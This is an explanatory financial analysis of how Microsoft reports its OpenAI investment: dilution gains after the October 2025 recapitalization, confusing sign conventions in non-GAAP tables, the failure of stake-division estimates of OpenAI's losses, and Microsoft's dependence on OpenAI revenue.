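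## Reading the gains and the revenue reported after October 2025

OpenAI reduced Microsoft's profit in every period up to September 2025, but added to it from October to December. Microsoft recorded a net gain on its OpenAI investments that quarter of $10.0 billion before tax and $7.6 billion after tax, a fifth of its net income. OpenAI was still losing money, and Microsoft attributes the gain in its December 10-Q mainly to dilution from the October recapitalization.

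### How a smaller stake gained book value

When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders who buy none of them own a smaller percentage of the company. Their stake can still gain book value, because the new investors' money adds to the company's net assets. Under US accounting rules, an equity-method investor in this position accounts for the change as if it had sold part of its stake and records the resulting gain or loss.

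Suppose an investor owns 30 percent of a company with net assets of $10 billion, so that its share is $3 billion. New investors pay $10 billion for shares that make up one sixth of the enlarged company. The first investor's percentage falls to 25, but the company now has net assets of $20 billion. The investor's gain is

(0.25 × $20 billion) − (0.30 × $10 billion) = $2 billion.

The newcomers paid $10 billion for a sixth of the net assets, a share worth $3.3 billion at book value. The other $6.7 billion benefits the existing owners, and 30 percent of that is the $2 billion gain. If the newcomers had paid only book value, there would have been no gain. Investors in OpenAI have paid far more than book value, so new funding can produce large gains for Microsoft.

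A recapitalization can have a similar effect without new money. Before October 2025, OpenAI counted many of its investors' interests as liabilities. Converting a liability into ordinary shares raises net assets by the amount of the liability. This probably accounts for part of Microsoft's gain, but Microsoft does not separate it from the effects of new funding or changed liquidation rights.

The gain brought in no cash, so Microsoft subtracted $9.9 billion of net gains on investments and derivatives from net income in its cash flow statement for the quarter. The gain increased the carrying amount of the investment, which is why Microsoft's equity-method investments grew to $11.5 billion by the end of December even though it had provided OpenAI with almost no new funding.

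The gain also does not measure profit at OpenAI, whose audited accounts point to an operating loss of about $13 billion for the second half of 2025. The $10.0 billion is a dilution gain net of Microsoft's share of OpenAI's ordinary losses. Microsoft does not publish the two components separately, but if its share of the losses had been $4.1 billion, as in the previous quarter, the dilution gain alone would have been about $14 billion.

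### Results from January to September 2026

Microsoft did not report another gain that large. From January to March 2026, OpenAI cost Microsoft $19 million before tax and $14 million after tax, too little to change earnings per share. Microsoft (2026) then reported an after-tax gain of $480 million for April to June. It gained another $207 million from July to September.

| Period | Reported (GAAP) net income | Adjustment as printed | Non-GAAP net income | Result on OpenAI |
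|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $27,747m | $3,086m | $30,833m | loss |
| October to December 2025 | $38,458m | $(7,583)m | $30,875m | gain |
| January to March 2026 | $31,778m | $14m | $31,792m | loss |
| April to June 2026 | $35,766m | $(480)m | $35,286m | gain |
| FY2026 | $133,749m | $(4,963)m | $128,786m | gain |
| July to September 2026 | $36,629m | $(207)m | $36,422m | gain |

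The quarterly results for FY2026 add up exactly to the annual gain of $4,963 million after tax, or $6.5 billion before tax. That gain more than offset the after-tax losses of FY2024 and FY2025, which totaled $4,746 million. Including the latest quarter, Microsoft has a cumulative after-tax gain of $424 million on OpenAI since July 2023. OpenAI's own net loss in 2025 was $60 billion.

More dilution may explain why the 2026 results are so close to zero. In the FY2026 10-K, Microsoft reports dilution gains from the recapitalization "and other funding activity". Its as-converted stake fell from about 27 percent in the March report to about 25 percent in June. Gains from OpenAI's new funding could have offset Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses. Other owners may instead have absorbed most of the losses under HLBV, the liquidation-based method that Microsoft uses, and the published totals are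 consistent with either explanation.

Microsoft's total for other income is a poor guide to OpenAI in these quarters. The total was $3.4 billion from April to June 2026, but OpenAI contributed only about $0.6 billion before tax. Microsoft also reported a $3.2 billion gain that quarter on its investment in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Microsoft's non-GAAP profit includes that gain because it excludes only the investments in OpenAI.

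### Negative numbers that mean gains

Microsoft's adjustment of $(207) million for July to September 2026 reflects a gain from OpenAI, not a loss. The column shows the adjustment that removes OpenAI's effect from profit, so a gain is subtracted and appears in brackets as a negative number.

The quickest check is to compare the two profit figures. If GAAP net income is higher than non-GAAP net income, OpenAI helped Microsoft; if it is lower, OpenAI hurt. For July to September 2026, the calculation is

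$36,629 million − $36,422 million = $207 million,

so Microsoft had a gain. The text below the tables is another check. For the December quarter, for example, Microsoft (2026) explains that net gains on OpenAI increased net income by $7.6 billion. Note 3 in the 10-Q uses the ordinary convention, in which brackets mean an expense or loss, so the same OpenAI gain can appear with opposite signs in two Microsoft documents.

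The two most recent releases have a further trap. Under the heading "Net Impact from OpenAI", the Microsoft release of October 2026 shows $(3,293) million, which looks like a much larger loss. It is the difference between the two years' adjustments:

−$207 million − $3,086 million = −$3,293 million.

OpenAI's effect on Microsoft's net income improved by $3,293 million, from a loss of $3,086 million to a gain of $207 million. This change accounts for 37 percent of the growth in Microsoft's reported profit over the year, which is why GAAP net income grew 32 percent but non-GAAP net income grew only 18 percent.

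The non-GAAP figure excludes gains and losses on the OpenAI investment but includes what Microsoft earns by selling services to OpenAI, so it doesn't show Microsoft's profit without OpenAI. If OpenAI buys $100 of computing power from Azure, Microsoft records $100 of revenue and OpenAI records $100 of cost. That cost increases OpenAI's loss, and Microsoft may record part of that loss under the equity method. The non-GAAP result includes the sale but excludes Microsoft's share of the loss, so it makes the relationship look better than it would if both were counted.

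### Dividing the 2026 results

The results since October 2025 are a stronger test of the method analysts used to estimate OpenAI's loss, which was to divide Microsoft's pre-tax charge by its percentage stake. The after-tax gain of $207 million for July to September 2026 is about $272 million before tax, at the usual 24 percent tax effect. With a 25 percent stake, the calculation is

$0.272 billion ÷ 0.25 = $1.1 billion.

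OpenAI would therefore have made a profit of $1.1 billion. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in that quarter, in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Using a different percentage for the stake would not correct the estimate, because dividing a gain by any stake still produces a profit.

The method also fails in the other quarters. For October to December 2025, dividing the $10.0 billion gain by 27 percent implies that OpenAI made a profit of $37 billion. The same calculation implies a loss of only $70 million in the next quarter and a profit of about $2.5 billion in the quarter after that.

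A 25 percent share of a $10.9 billion loss would have cost Microsoft about $2.7 billion before tax. Its actual result was $3.0 billion better than that. Part of the difference could come from new dilution gains, liquidation terms that protect Microsoft, a reporting lag, or items that OpenAI leaves out of its adjusted operating loss but includes in its net result.

The estimate of about $12 billion for July to September 2025 may still be right. Microsoft's finance chief attributed that quarter's increase entirely to the company's share of OpenAI's losses, so there was less reason to suspect that the figure included a financing gain. But the later quarters show that Microsoft can report a gain from OpenAI while OpenAI is losing money. To estimate OpenAI's loss by dividing Microsoft's result by its stake, a reader would first have to rule out dilution gains and establish how HLBV allocated the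 loss, and Microsoft does not publish enough to do that.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft's FY2026 10-K, filed in July 2026, was its first to state how much revenue it received from OpenAI. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments, or 7 percent of its total revenue of $331.8 billion. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in accounts receivable, equal to about three months of revenue from OpenAI at the year's average rate.

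Microsoft now also classifies OpenAI as a related party. Critics had complained that this classification was missing from the previous year's report. Microsoft gives no comparable revenue figure for FY2025, so the growth rate is unknown.

The accounting researcher Olga Usvyatsky suggested that the disclosure might be connected to OpenAI's preparations to list its shares, according to Yang's article *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Microsoft says it made the disclosure because accounting rules require it for related parties.

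*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI then rose to $10 billion in July to September 2026. That is about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and two thirds more than the quarterly average for FY2026. Bishop also notes that it is more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses for PCs and Surface devices.

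The Next Web gives the same figure, $10 billion, for OpenAI's revenue in that quarter. OpenAI's bills from Microsoft were therefore about as large as its revenue, so it had to cover staff, other suppliers and its remaining costs mostly from money it had raised.

Little of that money seems to have come from new Microsoft funding, which was only $0.3 billion between September 2025 and June 2026. However, OpenAI may still have been using cloud credits from earlier funding.

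### The 70 percent estimate

Soon after the 10-K appeared, several outlets reported that OpenAI supplied around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. Microsoft has never published that percentage. It comes from dividing the $24.1 billion by an estimate of Microsoft's total AI revenue in FY2026, about $34 billion, which Yang attributes to Bloomberg.

The estimate starts from Microsoft's earnings release for January to March 2026. In it, chief executive Satya Nadella says the AI business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, up 123 percent in a year (Microsoft, 2026). A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, so this one implies about $9.25 billion for the quarter, though Microsoft may have based it on a shorter period.

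Growth of 123 percent a year is about 22 percent a quarter if it is steady. Working backward and forward from $9.25 billion at that rate gives the following quarterly figures for FY2026:

$6.2 billion + $7.6 billion + $9.25 billion + $11.3 billion = $34.3 billion.

OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 70 percent of that total. This estimate depends most on the last quarter, for which the $11.3 billion is an extrapolation because Microsoft did not update its AI run rate in July 2026. If AI revenue had stayed at $9.25 billion that quarter, the annual total would have been $32.3 billion and OpenAI's share 75 percent.

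Definitions are a bigger problem than growth rates. A spokesperson confirmed that the $24.1 billion covers all sales to OpenAI and all revenue-sharing payments, but Microsoft does not explain exactly what its AI business includes. It might not count the ordinary storage and databases that OpenAI also needs. If so, those sales would be in the $24.1 billion but not in the $34 billion, and OpenAI's true share of AI revenue would be lower than the calculated share. Even so, Microsoft's AI revenue would have to exceed $48 billion before $24.1 billion was less than half of it. It is therefore safer to say that OpenAI accounts for more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue than to say 70 percent.

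### Earnings against dependence

Judged by revenue, there is a strong case that Microsoft has done well out of OpenAI. One year's revenue of $24.1 billion is more than twice the $10.3 billion of pre-tax losses that Microsoft recorded on its investment between July 2023 and September 2025. But revenue doesn't account for the cost of building and running the data centers that OpenAI uses. Prior (2026), in the Foreign Policy Journal, complains that Microsoft has disclosed the sales but not the margins on them.

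Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, which includes Azure, had an operating profit of 42 percent of revenue in the nine months to March 2026. If sales to OpenAI earned roughly that margin, they would have produced about $10 billion of operating profit in FY2026 alone, about as much as the $10.3 billion of investment losses.

The actual margin could be well above or below 42 percent. A customer as large as OpenAI can probably negotiate low prices for computing power, which would reduce the margin. The segment's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing its services, fell from 61 percent to 56 percent between the March quarters of 2025 and 2026. That is consistent with AI services being less profitable than older ones, but Microsoft does not report a separate margin for OpenAI. Revenue-sharing payments raise the margin because they cost Microsoft almost nothing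 to collect.

Any estimate of the profit therefore depends heavily on the split between services and revenue sharing. According to Yang, KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader also called the split a key open question, but he was more interested in the quality of the business, which he would rate more highly if more of the revenue came from services. Services may be less profitable than revenue sharing, so a split that reassured Ader could still mean lower earnings. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) also notes that the details of the revenue remained unclear after the October results.

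The opposing worry is that so much revenue comes from one customer that loses money. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, treats this concentration as a serious risk for Microsoft. OpenAI can keep buying at this rate only while its sales grow quickly or investors continue to fund it. In October 2025, it promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. That equals 37 percent of the $677 billion in contracted commercial sales that Microsoft had yet to deliver at the end of September 2026, although OpenAI has presumably used some of the commitment already.

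There are signs of demand from other customers. Microsoft's undelivered commercial contracts grew by $51 billion from April to June 2026, and Yang reports that most of that growth came from customers other than AI startups. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic and is developing its own models, but these efforts had not yet reduced OpenAI's share of its AI revenue by much.

The amounts directly at risk on Microsoft's balance sheet are modest for a company of its size. The $6.0 billion receivable, the $12.0 billion carrying amount of all its equity-method investments and the $1.1 billion it has yet to fund total $19.1 billion, about a seventh of its FY2026 net income. This total overstates the exposure because some of those investments are in companies other than OpenAI.

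Microsoft has far more at stake in the computing capacity it is building. It spent $80 billion on property and equipment in the nine months to March 2026, up from $47 billion a year earlier, though it does not report how much of that was for OpenAI. If OpenAI cut its orders while other customers were waiting for computing power, Microsoft could sell much of the capacity to those customers. If demand for AI fell generally, Microsoft would have fewer buyers and the same depreciation costs.
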